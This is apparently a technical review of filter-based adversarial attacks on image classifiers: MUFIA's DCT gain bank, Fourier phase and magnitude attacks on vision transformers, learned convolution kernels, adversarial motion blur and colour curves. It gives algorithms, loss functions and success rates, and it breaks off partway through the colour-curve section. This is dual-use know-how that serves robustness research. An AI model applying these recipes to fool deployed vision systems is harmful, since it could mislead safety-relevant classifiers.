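An attacker can learn how strongly to amplify or weaken the patterns an image already contains, instead of adding new ones. Each gain multiplies the amount of a pattern already in the image, so the same gains change different images by different amounts. Halving pattern 1 changes the end pixels of the ramp (10, 20, 30, 40) by 7.3 brightness steps each, but changes no pixel of the flickering row (20, 30, 20, 30) by more than 1.3.

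Some earlier attacks came close to this idea. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks* (2022) explains that AdvDrop (Duan and colleagues, 2021) learns the quantization table that JPEG compression uses to round DCT weights. Larger table entries round more of the weak patterns to zero. Because AdvDrop can only discard information, it rarely makes the model confident in its wrong answer. Long and colleagues multiply the DCT weights by a mask, but *Exploring Frequencies via Feature Mixing and Meta-Learning for Improving Adversarial Transferability* (2024) describes that mask as random and used to vary the images during the attack.

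### The MUFIA algorithm

Machiraju and colleagues developed MUFIA, the Multiplicative Filter Attack, to find kinds of image damage that existing tests miss. The usual test, Common Corruptions, applies 15 fixed types of damage such as fog, motion blur and noise, and a model that copes with all of them may still fail on a new one. MUFIA searches, image by image, for a combination of gains that makes the model fail:

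1. Convert the image from RGB to YCbCr, which separates brightness (luma, Y) from colour (chroma, Cb and Cr). Leave the chroma alone, to avoid effects such as a neon sky.
2. Divide the luma into blocks of $N \times N$ pixels and apply the DCT to each block.
3. Create an $N \times N$ matrix $Q$ of gains, all equal to 1, which leaves the image unchanged.
4. Multiply the DCT of every block, entry by entry, by $Q$.
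5. Invert the DCT, reassemble the blocks, put the chroma back and convert to RGB.
6. Run the classifier, compute the loss, adjust $Q$ by gradient descent and return to step 4.

Because all blocks share one $Q$, the slope of the loss with respect to a single gain is a sum over blocks:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial Q_{ij}} = \sum_b Y^{b}_{ij}\, G^{b}_{ij},$$

where $Y^b$ is the DCT of the luma in block $b$ and $G^b$ is the DCT of the loss gradient there. The slope is large only if the image contains the pattern and the model reacts to it. However, Machiraju and colleagues use the Adam optimiser, which divides each slope by its own recent size. With their learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves almost every gain by about 0.1, even if its pattern is very faint.

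They set $N = 32$ for CIFAR images, so one block covers the whole image and $Q$ acts as a true filter with mirrored borders. For ImageNet they set $N = 56$, which divides a 224-pixel image into 16 blocks. Pattern $k$ of a 56-pixel block corresponds to $2k$ cycles per image. The attack filters each block separately, which can leave small steps at the block edges, as strong JPEG compression does.

### A filter bank with four gains

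The smallest useful case has blocks of 2 × 2 pixels. The four gains control the average brightness ($q_{00}$), the difference between left and right ($q_{01}$), the difference between top and bottom ($q_{10}$), and the difference between the two diagonals ($q_{11}$). For example, a block from an image of vertical stripes might have 120 in both left pixels and 80 in both right pixels. Suppose the attack has reached the gains in the third column.

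| Pattern | Weight in the block | Gain | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average brightness | 200 | 0.8 | 160 |
| Left–right | 40 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Top–bottom | 0 | any | 0 |
| Diagonal | 0 | any | 0 |

Inverting the DCT gives 110 on the left and 50 on the right. The block is darker on average (80, down from 100), and its stripes are stronger (a gap of 60, up from 40). The last two gains have no effect because the block does not contain the patterns they scale.

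Machiraju and colleagues ran this experiment on synthetic images with a ten-class ResNet-50, looking for any change in the network's original prediction. On an image of one uniform colour, only $q_{00}$ has any effect, and MUFIA changed the prediction by darkening the image. On vertical stripes, it lowered the brightness and strengthened the stripes, as in the table. These tests confirm that, at least with only four gains, the algorithm finds the ones that matter.

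### The two loss terms

The attack minimises

$$\max\big(\cos(f(\hat{x}),\, c) + \kappa,\; 0\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\big(1 - \cos(D(\hat{x}),\, D(x))\big).$$

In this formula, $f(\hat{x})$ is the list of the network's raw class scores for the filtered image $\hat{x}$, $c$ is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, $D$ is the blockwise DCT, and cos is cosine similarity. Machiraju and colleagues use $\kappa = 0.99$, $\lambda = 20$ and 100 steps.

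The first cosine is the correct class's score divided by the Euclidean length of the score vector. It falls as the correct class's score drops relative to the others. The term reaches zero only at a cosine of −0.99, where the correct class's score must be negative and about seven times as large in magnitude as the combined length of the other scores. A network gives a wrong answer long before that, so in practice this term keeps influencing the optimization throughout the attack.

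The second term limits the distortion. The first term is at most 1.99 at the start, so an attack that lowers the total loss cannot end with a DCT similarity below about 0.9. However, cosine similarity ignores overall scale, so when it is applied to luma, dimming the whole picture evenly, for example by halving every value, adds no penalty. Removing fine detail adds little, because most of a photograph's energy is in its average brightness and slow patterns. For example, blurring the flickering row (20, 30, 20, 30) into (22.5, 25, 25, 27.5) removes most of the flicker and adds only 0.24 to the loss.

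Attacks more often use cross-entropy, the standard training loss, as the first term. On CIFAR-10 with $\lambda = 20$, it often produced images that people would struggle to classify, yet the network's accuracy was still about 20%. Raising $\lambda$ to 1,000 preserved the images better, but accuracy rose to 75%. Machiraju and colleagues argue that the cosine works better because its gradient is steady and it stops at $-\kappa$. The stopping point can hardly matter when $\kappa = 0.99$. More likely, the cosine works better because it is bounded, whereas cross-entropy can grow without limit and outweigh any fixed penalty on the distortion.

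In a smaller test with 8-pixel blocks and 10 steps, the attack stopped working once $\lambda$ exceeded about 5, regardless of $\kappa$. The attack succeeded at $\lambda = 20$ in the main experiments, which used larger blocks and more steps. In a separate test, larger blocks made the attack stronger but also distorted the image more.

### Accuracy under MUFIA

Machiraju and colleagues attacked ordinary networks and networks trained to withstand image damage, including some trained with AugMix or PRIME, which randomly alter the training images. The researchers also attacked the models that were then the best on corrupted images, CARD for the CIFAR datasets and DeiT-B for ImageNet. CARD is an ensemble of networks with 95% of their weights removed, and DeiT-B is a vision transformer.

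| Dataset | Model | Undamaged images | Common Corruptions | MUFIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.72% | 39.48% | 0.71% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, AugMix | 77.34% | 49.33% | 0.44% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, PRIME | 75.30% | 56.40% | 0.45% |
| ImageNet | DeiT-B | 81.38% | 67.55% | 6.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 95.25% | 73.46% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNeXt, AugMix | 95.83% | 89.09% | 0% |
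| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, PRIME | 93.06% | 89.05% | 2.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | CARD | 96.56% | 92.78% | 38.71% |

The average LPIPS of the filtered images ranged from 0.08 to 0.24 across models and datasets. CARD was much less robust on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, where its accuracy fell from 79.93% to 13.31%.

The last two columns of the table do not establish Machiraju and colleagues' conclusion that training on random alterations may not generalize to new kinds of real-world damage. Common Corruptions applies damage without regard to the model and averages the results, while MUFIA uses the model's gradients to find bad gains for each image. A worst case is bound to look worse than an average, even when both involve blur and brightness. The results do show that a filter that cannot add anything new to a picture can fool these networks, including those trained to tolerate blur.

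### Which gains change

MUFIA can change any frequency, so the gains it learns may indicate which frequencies a model depends on. For each model and dataset, Machiraju and colleagues took the median of each gain over all images. The high-frequency gains moved away from 1 in every case. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the low-frequency gains of most models stayed closer to 1, and some did not move at all. The exception was CARD, whose low-frequency gains fell sharply, which made the objects harder to see. On ImageNet, the median low-frequency gains fell for all models, though less than for CARD, and the images became darker and blurrier.

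They read this as evidence of frequency bias, reasoning that a model must rely on high frequencies if an attack can fool it without changing low ones. The contrast between the datasets does fit the gradient measurements of Maiya and colleagues, who found that networks respond mainly to high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and to low-to-middle ones on ImageNet.

But a learned gain also reflects how easy it was to change. The similarity term barely penalises the loss of fine detail, and Adam moves the gains of faint patterns about as fast as those of strong ones. High-frequency gains would therefore probably drift even if the model depended only slightly on high frequencies. A median can also hide changes that go in opposite directions on different images, and individual images do differ from it. In one DeiT-B example, MUFIA left the lowest frequencies unchanged and made the picture grainy.

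The frequency scale also differs between the two datasets. The second-lowest gain along an axis controls half a cycle per image on CIFAR and two cycles per image on ImageNet, so the low-frequency corner of the filter bank covers a wider range of image frequencies on ImageNet.

### Restricting the gains to low frequencies

MUFIA is not a low-frequency attack by design, but a small change would make it one. The attacker chooses a frequency ratio $r$ and fixes all the higher gains at 1:

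$$Q_{ij} = 1 \quad \text{whenever } i \ge rN \text{ or } j \ge rN.$$

The perturbation is $(Q_{ij} - 1)\,Y_{ij}$, so it is zero at every fixed entry and leaves fine texture unchanged. For ImageNet blocks of 56 pixels, $r = 1/8$ leaves 7 × 7 = 49 free gains, and the highest frequency they control is 12 cycles per image along each axis. Steps at the block edges would still add some high-frequency energy. Applying the DCT to the whole luma channel would avoid these steps but would require 28 × 28 = 784 gains. Clipping to the valid pixel range would then be the only remaining source of high-frequency energy.

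Machiraju and colleagues did not test this version, and nobody else appears to have published such a test. The existing evidence is mixed. Guo and colleagues fooled ResNet-50 on every ImageNet photograph with added patterns at $r = 1/8$, so adversarial directions do exist in that band. An attack with gains can produce only some of those perturbations at a reasonable size, because it changes each frequency in proportion to what the image already contains. The median filter banks suggest that low-frequency gains alone would do poorly on most CIFAR models and better on ImageNet. However, *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) reports that ordinarily trained ImageNet networks are most sensitive to medium and high frequencies, and adversarially trained ones to low frequencies. In *Frame the adversary*, Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026) still consider it unclear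 whether and how attacks should rely on particular frequencies.

### Changing magnitude, phase or pixels

The DCT gives each pattern a single number. The Fourier transform gives each frequency two: a magnitude, which is the strength of the wave, and a phase, which sets where its crests lie. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, built a framework that can attack either one, or the pixels directly. With $M$ and $\phi$ for the image's magnitudes and phases, the attacked image is

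$$X' = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big\{(M \odot \delta_{\text{mag}})\, e^{i(\phi + \delta_{\text{phase}})}\big\} + \delta_{\text{pixel}},$$

clipped to the valid pixel range. The magnitude attack learns only $\delta_{\text{mag}}$, a table of gains that starts from no change, as $Q$ does in MUFIA. The phase attack learns only $\delta_{\text{phase}}$, and the pixel attack only $\delta_{\text{pixel}}$. They also tried adding to the magnitudes instead of multiplying them, but it did not optimise well because magnitudes vary so widely across the spectrum.

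Engineers call a phase-only change an all-pass filter. It multiplies each frequency by $e^{i\delta}$, a complex number of size 1, so every wave keeps its strength and only its position changes. For example, the pixel row (30, 20, 10, 20) is a single wave around an average of 20. A gain of ½ flattens it to (25, 20, 15, 20), while a quarter-cycle change of phase moves it one pixel along, to (20, 30, 20, 10). A filter with only positive gains, called a zero-phase filter, cannot move a wave. *Frequency-Domain Membership Inference Does Not Beat Confidence Thresholding* (2026) uses one to weaken high frequencies, so that the effect of weakening them cannot be confused with the effect of shifting them. MUFIA does not force its gains to be positive, and a negative gain would swap the light and dark parts of a pattern. Kim, Kim and Lee prevent this by clipping the magnitudes at zero.

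The all-pass form can perturb high frequencies as well as low ones. Changing the phase at a frequency by $\delta$ produces a perturbation with the image's magnitude at that frequency times $2\sin(|\delta|/2)$, so a phase change of 0.1 radians perturbs the image about as much as a gain of 1.1. If the attack changed all phases by the same amount, most of the perturbation's energy would be at low frequencies, where photographs have most of their energy, but the optimiser can make larger phase changes at high frequencies.

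All three attacks minimise the same loss,

$$\lambda\, L_2(X', X) - \mathrm{CE}(f(X'),\, y),$$

where $L_2$ measures the difference in pixels and CE is the cross-entropy for the correct label $y$. A large $\lambda$ gives a faint perturbation. Kim, Kim and Lee varied $\lambda$ from 1 to 1,000,000 and compared success rates at equal PSNR. This matters because a ranking at one strength can change at another.

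### Convolutional networks and transformers

All the attacks succeeded on almost every image when the distortion was large enough. At smaller distortions, the pixel attack was the strongest on the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, and the phase attack was the strongest on the vision transformers ViT-B and ViT-L and on Swin-B, a transformer that compares patches within small windows. The magnitude attack was usually weaker than the phase attack. At success rates high enough to interest an attacker, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets against the pixel attack but more vulnerable to the other two. Above about 45 to 50 dB, where fewer attacks succeed, the ResNets were more vulnerable than all the transformers to the pixel attack. In that range, some transformers, including the ViTs, were about as robust as the ResNets against the magnitude and phase attacks.

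DeiT-S, a small transformer, behaved more like a ResNet. Its developers had trained it to imitate a convolutional network. A version trained without this imitation was, like the other transformers, most vulnerable to phase changes, so which attack works best depends on a model's training as well as its architecture.

The spectrum of the phase attack's perturbations also depended on the model, with distortion concentrated at high frequencies on ResNet-50 and at low frequencies on the transformers.

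Kim, Kim and Lee then restricted the phase attack to part of the spectrum, either the two lowest frequency regions or the highest.

| Model | Result of restricting the phase attack |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | The high band alone beat the whole spectrum |
| ViT-B | The whole spectrum was strongest and the high band alone was weakest |

The low band therefore came in between for ViT-B. Kim, Kim and Lee explain that an effective perturbation of this model needs both low and intermediate frequencies, and the restriction excluded the intermediate ones. This is the closest published experiment to a low-frequency version of MUFIA, although it changes phases rather than gains.

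The ResNet-50 result would not occur with a perfect optimiser, because an attack on the whole spectrum could always leave the other frequencies unchanged. Having fewer parameters to optimise evidently made the search easier. Combining the attacks also suggests this, since changing magnitude and phase together was no better than changing one of them on ResNets, and was weaker on transformers.

The same reasoning applies to the main comparison, because a pixel attack can produce every image that a phase attack can. When the phase attack does better on a transformer, it must be because gradient descent finds good perturbations more easily by adjusting phases. The vulnerability is real, but the ranking of the attacks partly depends on the optimiser, which ran for at most 1,000 steps and stopped after five steps without improvement.

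### Why phase matters to transformers

One of Kim, Kim and Lee's two explanations is that transformers depend heavily on phase. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) cites work from 1981 onwards for the view that people recognize objects mainly by phase. To test the models, Kim, Kim and Lee combined the magnitudes of one photograph with the phases of another.

| Model | Class of the photograph that supplied the phases | Class of the photograph that supplied the magnitudes | Some other class |
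|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.04% | 0.11% | 97.85% |
| ViT-B | 33.92% | 0.26% | 65.82% |

Both models' predictions followed the phases more often than the magnitudes, and ViT-B's did so far more often than ResNet-50's. In a second test, ViT-B still had an accuracy of 85.6% after all magnitudes were reduced by 90%, whereas shrinking the phases did more harm. This test is less convincing because reducing every magnitude equally only makes the picture ten times darker and leaves its shapes intact. It gives little evidence about what would happen if an attacker changed the magnitudes unevenly.

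The other explanation concerns the model's internal features. Kim, Kim and Lee moved in a straight line from the original image to the attacked one and measured how sharply the features changed direction. In ViT-B and Swin-B, the features turned sharply along the path to a pixel-attacked image and hardly at all along the path to a phase-attacked one. They conclude that phase attacks, which change the pixels nonlinearly, are better suited to a nonlinear model. However, the test used straight lines through pixel space for both attacks, so it compares the final attacked images, not the paths the attacks took to reach them.

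### Later uses of the phase attack

*Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) reran the three attacks on ImageNet before testing whether a diffusion model could remove the perturbations. It used only $\lambda = 50{,}000$ and found the following accuracies.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.69% | 80.47% | 84.57% |
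| Pixel | 1.17% | 0.16% | 0.07% |
| Magnitude | 12.96% | 1.89% | 0% |
| Phase | 12.73% | 1.92% | 0% |
| Magnitude and phase | 9.70% | 0.46% | 0% |

The pixel attack again did the most damage to ResNet-50. It also beat the phase attack on ViT-B, which seems to contradict Kim, Kim and Lee. But the size of the distortion can vary even when $\lambda$ is fixed, so the pixel attack may have succeeded by changing the image more. The distortions were mostly high-frequency on ResNet-50 and mid-to-low-frequency on the two transformers, which agrees with the earlier finding.

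By 2026, phase changes had also become a training tool. Sharshar, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseAT*, use them to help medical image classifiers cope with pictures from unfamiliar hospitals. Like MUFIA, PhaseAT changes only the luma. It keeps every magnitude fixed, limits each phase change to a bound $\epsilon$, and takes five steps to raise the loss:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\delta + \eta\, W \odot \mathrm{sign}(G)\big), \qquad G = -2\,\mathrm{Im}(G_X \odot X).$$

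$X$ is the spectrum of the luma, $G_X$ is the gradient with respect to it, Im takes the imaginary part, and $\eta$ is the step size. The mask $W$ ranges from 0 to 1 and gives the largest steps to the frequencies with the largest $|G|$. Because $G$ contains the factor $X$, frequencies that are strong in the image tend to get larger steps, which would favor low frequencies in most pictures. MUFIA uses Adam, which tends to even out the steps instead.

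The network then trains on the original and altered images with equal weight. Sharshar and colleagues trained it on tissue images from one hospital and tested it on four others. In the best case, PhaseAT raised average accuracy from 52.08% with ordinary training to 74.31%, while the best competing method reached 72.08%. When the training images came from another hospital, PhaseAT reached 58.64%, slightly below the 58.72% of a method that alters image intensities.

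## Learning a convolution kernel

An attacker can also learn the weights of a convolution kernel, which determine the gain at each frequency. This allows much less freedom than MUFIA's filter bank. A 3 × 3 kernel has only nine weights, so its gains vary smoothly across the spectrum, and the attacker cannot change one frequency's gain without changing its neighbours'.

### One kernel for all images

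Warnecke and Rieck convolve the image $x$ with a small kernel $k$ and add the result to the image, so the perturbation is $\delta = x * k$. They took the idea from edge detection. Maps of the pixels that matter most to a network's decision look much like the output of an edge detector, and under certain conditions these maps equal the gradient that an attacker would follow. Their first attack therefore subtracts an image's edges, using the Sobel filter, a standard edge detector. It needs no access to the model, but at equal PSNR it did worse than random noise on one network, equally well on a second and slightly better on a third.

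Their second attack learns the kernel by solving

$$\min_k \; -\sum_{x \in D} L\big(x + x * k,\; f(x)\big) + \lambda \lVert k \rVert_2^2.$$

$D$ is a set of training images, and $f(x)$ is the model's own prediction for the clean image, so the attacker doesn't need the correct labels. The first term raises the loss, and the second penalises large weights. Training starts from random weights, makes 25 passes over the images and requires the model's gradients. Afterwards, attacking a new image takes a single convolution. Summing the outputs of several kernels would not help, because one kernel with the summed weights gives the same result.

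A shared kernel is learned once for all images, as was the fixed pattern in the earlier *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016), which fools a network when added to almost any picture. The kernel, however, gives each picture its own perturbation, computed from that picture's content.

Warnecke and Rieck used 10,000 photographs from ImageNet V2, a later collection with no images in common with ImageNet. They kept 5,000 for testing, 3,000 for training and 2,000 for validation, and attacked three ImageNet networks: VGG-13, ResNet-50 and Inception v3. Because $\lambda$ does not fix the size of the perturbation in advance, they trained kernels with many values between 0 and 0.1 and compared those with a PSNR of about 20 dB. Warnecke and Rieck report these success rates:

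| Kernel | Network | 100 training images | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | VGG-13 | 56% | 75% | 80% |
| 3 × 3 | ResNet-50 | 18% | 46% | 51% |
| 3 × 3 | Inception v3 | 10% | 32% | 31% |
| 5 × 5 | VGG-13 | 77% | 92% | 94% |
| 5 × 5 | ResNet-50 | 50% | 69% | 68% |
| 5 × 5 | Inception v3 | 28% | 45% | 48% |

The Sobel attack reached 27% on VGG-13. The 5 × 5 kernels trained on 100 images roughly match the 3 × 3 kernels trained on 1,000 or more. Differences of one or two percentage points mean little, because the PSNR of the chosen kernels varies slightly around 20. The paper's introduction gives a rate of up to 94% for the 3 × 3 kernels, but only a 5 × 5 kernel reached it.

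Any change of prediction counts as a success. The success rate therefore includes images that the network had already misclassified, as well as changes between similar classes, such as from one dog breed (affenpinscher) to another (standard schnauzer). The kernels also worked on networks they were not trained on, though somewhat less effectively.

### The frequency response of a learned kernel

Warnecke and Rieck print a 3 × 3 kernel for the first colour channel of ResNet-50. Grouped by position, its weights are:

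| Position in the kernel | Weights | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Corners (top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right) | −0.54, −0.53, −0.51, −0.53 | −2.11 |
| Edges (top, left, right, bottom) | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.81 | 3.21 |
| Centre | −1.00 | −1.00 |

A 3×3 kernel multiplies a constant image by the sum of its nine weights. If the image instead alternates in sign from pixel to pixel, the weights on pixels whose sign is opposite to the centre's are subtracted from the sum rather than added.

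| Pattern | Response |
|---|---|
| Constant brightness | −2.11 + 3.21 − 1.00 = 0.10 |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel wide | 1.12 |
| Horizontal stripes, one pixel wide | 1.10 |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | −2.11 − 3.21 − 1.00 = −6.32 |

In the first and last rows, the three numbers are the contributions of the corners, the edges and the centre. The response to the finest checkerboard is about 63 times the response to a constant image, though the printed weights have only two decimals, so the true ratio could be between about 45 and 105. Over the lowest eighth of the frequencies along each axis, up to 13.5 cycles on a 224-pixel image, the response stays between 0.10 and 0.16. The perturbation is therefore high-pass, containing little of the image's slow variation and strongly amplifying its finest detail.

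The other 3 × 3 kernels are similar. Across all three networks and colour channels, the response to a constant image is between 0.01 and 0.29, and the response to the checkerboard is between 1.9 and 7.5. The 5 × 5 kernel for the second channel of ResNet-50 is closer to a band-pass filter. Its response is 0.17 for a constant image and 1.27 for the checkerboard, but 5.25 for diagonal stripes in one direction with 56 cycles along each axis.

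These numbers are relative, because Warnecke and Rieck scale each printed kernel so that its largest weight is 1. If the real kernel is $s$ times the printed one, the whole filter has a gain of $1 - 6.32s$ for the checkerboard. At $s = 0.16$ the filter would erase the checkerboard, and above $s = 0.32$ it would amplify the pattern and swap its light and dark squares. Amplification seems more likely at a PSNR of 20, since few photographs contain so much fine detail that removing it alone would change a typical pixel by 25 steps.

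The wrong labels also suggest that the kernel adds a texture to the image. With a 5 × 5 kernel at a PSNR of 30, ResNet-50 labelled 39.1% of the successfully attacked images "window screen", and the next most common labels were "strainer" and "spider web".

The kernel's small size explains the preference for high frequencies better than the penalty on $k$ does. The penalty does not favor any frequency, because the sum of the squared weights equals the average squared response over all frequencies. A 3 × 3 kernel is too small to distinguish a slow wave from constant brightness, so at low frequencies it can only make the picture brighter or darker and scale its contrast. The result therefore does not show that these networks resist low-frequency perturbations.

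### Keeping a kernel low-pass

A common constraint requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. When $x * k$ replaces the image, each new pixel is then a weighted average of old ones. Apart from effects at the borders, the average brightness stays the same, and no frequency's gain can exceed 1 in magnitude. This rules out sharpening and the amplified checkerboard. It also removes the need for clipping, which could introduce new frequencies.

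However, it does not guarantee a low-pass filter. A kernel whose only nonzero weight is a 1 next to the centre shifts the picture by one pixel and keeps all its detail. The kernel (½, 0, ½) turns the alternating row (20, 30, 20, 30, …) into (30, 20, 30, 20, …), which has the same contrast, but erases a lower-frequency wave that repeats every four pixels.

Non-negative weights have a different effect if the attacker adds $x * k$ to the image, as Warnecke and Rieck do. Weights that sum to one would then roughly double the brightness, so the attacker must scale them down. With a sum of 0.1, for example, a blur kernel adds a faint blurred copy of the photograph. This copy is mostly low-frequency and leaves the fine detail in place. Warnecke and Rieck did not train a kernel of this kind.

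A Gaussian kernel is more restrictive. For a pattern of $\nu$ cycles per pixel, its gain is

$$\exp(-2\pi^2\sigma^2\nu^2),$$

which is always positive and falls steadily with frequency. This rules out shifts, double images and swapped light and dark. The attacker can only choose the width $\sigma$, which sets how much fine detail to remove.

Zhao and Li (2020), in *Blurring Fools the Network*, learned this width by gradient descent, separately for each colour channel. On ResNet-50, the error rate was 47.6% with a 3 × 3 kernel and 95.2% with a 9 × 9 kernel. The learning seems to have contributed nothing, because a single 9 × 9 blur at the starting width already fooled the network on 98.1% of images. The starting width was 10 pixels, so the corner weights were 85% of the centre weight and the blur was almost uniform. Cutting off a wide Gaussian also removes the guarantee that it won't reverse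 any frequency. For example, a uniform 3-pixel blur reverses a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next and leaves it at a third of its original strength. The test used only 250 images from five classes.

The attacker can also leave the weights free and add a penalty on the response $K$ of the kernel above a chosen cut-off $c$:

$$\gamma \sum_{\nu > c} |K(\nu)|^2.$$

With $\delta = x * k$, this discourages high frequencies in the perturbation. They can still appear if they raise the loss enough to outweigh the penalty, and changes in overall brightness are still allowed. The kernel must also be large enough to separate frequencies above and below the cut-off. For a cut-off of 13.5 cycles on a 224-pixel image, one cycle is about 17 pixels, so a 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 kernel is far too small. Kim and colleagues also use a spectral penalty in BlurGuard, but to shape added noise.

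### Adversarial motion blur

When an object moves while the shutter is open, the camera records an average of many shifted copies of it. Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*, turned this into an attack called ABBA. (The first author is Qing Guo, not the Chuan Guo who studied low-frequency perturbations.) They began with a more general attack that gives each pixel $p$ its own kernel:

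$$x'_p = \sum_{q} k_{pq}\, x_q, \qquad \sum_q k_{pq} = 1.$$

Each pixel may have at most 15 nonzero weights, and its own weight must be the largest. The stated constraints allow negative weights, but the paper mentions softmax as the usual way to make the weights sum to one, and softmax would exclude negative weights.

This is no longer a convolution, so the filter has no fixed gain at each frequency. Even with non-negative weights, each pixel can move towards any of its neighbours regardless of what the next pixel does. The result looks like added noise wherever the image has texture. ABBA makes it look like motion as follows:

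1. Find the main object with PoolNet, a network that separates it from the background.
2. Choose one movement for the object and one for the background, each at most 0.4 of the image size along either axis.
3. Divide each movement into equal steps and make a shifted copy of the image for each step.
4. Add up the copies, using the same weights for all pixels in a region.
5. Adjust the weights and movements by gradient ascent on the loss, and stop after ten iterations or when the network gives a wrong answer.

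This leaves at most 34 numbers to set, since each region has 15 weights and two movement values. The per-pixel attack has about 1.3 million weights on a 299×299-pixel image, five for each pixel value. The white-box success rates on four convolutional networks were as follows.

| Blur | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kernel per pixel | 89.2% | 88.1% | 92.0% | 86.2% |
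| One for the object, one for the background (ABBA) | 65.6% | 74.9% | 71.6% | 73.1% |
| One kernel for the whole image | 62.4% | 66.7% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Ordinary Gaussian blur | 34.7% | 26.7% | 20.1% | 32.5% |
| Ordinary defocus blur | 30.0% | 36.2% | 23.4% | 36.8% |

Moving the object and background separately adds only 3 to 8 percentage points. Blurring just one of them works much worse. On Inception v3, the success rate was 21.0% for the object alone and 30.9% for the background alone. With the loosest limits on the weights and movements, ABBA reached 94.8% on that network, but the images were visibly worse.

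Much of ABBA's strength comes from uneven weights. When Qing Guo and colleagues made all the weights equal and optimised only the movements, the attack's success rate on Inception v3 fell from 65.3% to 36.4%. Equal weights produce a more realistic blur because they correspond to movement at constant speed.

Equal and uneven weights also affect spatial frequencies differently. Along the direction of movement, the gain of fifteen equal weights, one pixel apart, first falls to zero at 20 cycles across a 299-pixel image. Detail that varies at right angles to the movement survives. Uneven weights can produce several distinct ghost images, which preserve some high frequencies.

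To test whether real motion could have the same effect, the researchers used a driving simulator with 70 cars, each seen from a viewpoint at which Inception v3 recognized it. They optimized the movement with equal weights, moved the simulated camera along the resulting path and averaged the frames. The network misclassified 85.3% of the averaged images, compared with 97.6% for the digital attack. Both rates are well above those for photographs, so the cars were evidently easier targets. A few tests with a real phone also worked, but the researchers set the distance by trial and error.

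### Blur from cameras and lenses

Physical blur limits the attacker to kernels that a camera can produce. *Learning to Adversarially Blur Visual Object Tracking* (2021) extends the motion attack to systems that follow an object through a video, either optimising the movement and the weights for each frame or training a network to predict them. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) models the narrower case of a camera whose stabilisation sensor resonates at about 26 kHz. The image then swings back and forth some 866 times during one frame. Because the swing slows at each end, most of the kernel's weight lies at the two ends, whatever the exact frequency. Ten shifted copies of the image approximate this kernel well enough to optimise the attack by gradient descent.

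An attacker can also tune the kernel of a defocus blur. The AdvBokeh attack in *Natural & Adversarial Bokeh Rendering via Circle-of-Confusion Predictive Network* (2021) uses scene depth to guide the blur, and it fooled four image classifiers with high success rates. In *Light Lies*, Kim, Kim and Song (2021) put a programmable optical element inside a camera and optimised how it shifts the phase of incoming light. They demonstrated the attack on real hardware, and its perturbations did not resemble defocus, astigmatism or other common lens errors.

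A kernel that varies across the image can be realistic. *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (2023) notes that the blur of a real lens typically changes from the centre of the picture to the edge. But it changes gradually, whereas the per-pixel attack can give neighbouring pixels unrelated kernels.

### Shared and individually fitted kernels

ABBA tested one kernel per image against one per pixel on the same images and networks, so its results show the benefit of fitting more kernels to an image. On Inception v3, success rose from 62.4% with one kernel per image to 89.2% with one per pixel. No similar test compares one kernel for all images with one kernel per image. Warnecke and Rieck's 51% on ResNet-50 is not directly comparable with ABBA's results because it comes from a tiny kernel at a fixed PSNR, while ABBA limits the number of weights and the length of the movement.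 A shared kernel has the practical advantage that the attacker needs no gradients for new images.

In *NAPPure*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2025) fitted one kernel to each image and let each weight differ by at most 0.025 from its value in a uniform blur.

| Images | Kernel | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 × 5 | 96.68% | 9.57% |
| Traffic signs | 5 × 5 | 95.11% | 57.42% |
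| ImageNet | 15 × 15 | 75.78% | 11.33% |

The traffic signs and CIFAR-10 pictures are the same size, 32 pixels wide, so the large difference must come from the content or the networks. Nan and colleagues do not report accuracy under the uniform blur alone, so the effect of fitting the kernel is unclear.

The same limit of 0.025 is also looser, relative to the weights, for the larger kernel. A uniform 5 × 5 kernel has weights of 0.04, so they all stay positive. A uniform 15 × 15 kernel has weights of only 0.0044, so the attacker can make many of them negative, and the kernel need not act as a blur.

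All the classifier attacks here with published success rates target convolutional networks. Evidence on newer models mostly concerns ordinary blur. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation of 84 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, in which sensitivity to blur depended strongly on the image encoder's architecture.

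## Learning smooth changes of brightness and colour

Most filters in photo-editing software change each pixel according to its own value, its position in the frame or the object it belongs to. The main attacks that tune such filters date from 2019 to 2022, and their success rates were measured on image classifiers from that period or earlier.

### A learned colour curve

Adversarial Color Enhancement (ACE) fits a colour curve, like those in Photoshop, to each image so that a classifier fails. Its developers, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), reworked it into AdvCF in *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space*. The AdvCF curve consists of $K$ straight pieces of equal width. For a pixel value $x$ between 0 and 1 that falls in piece $k$, the new value is

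$$F(x) = \frac{\sum_{i<k} \theta_i + \big(Kx - (k-1)\big)\,\theta_k}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} \theta_i}.$$

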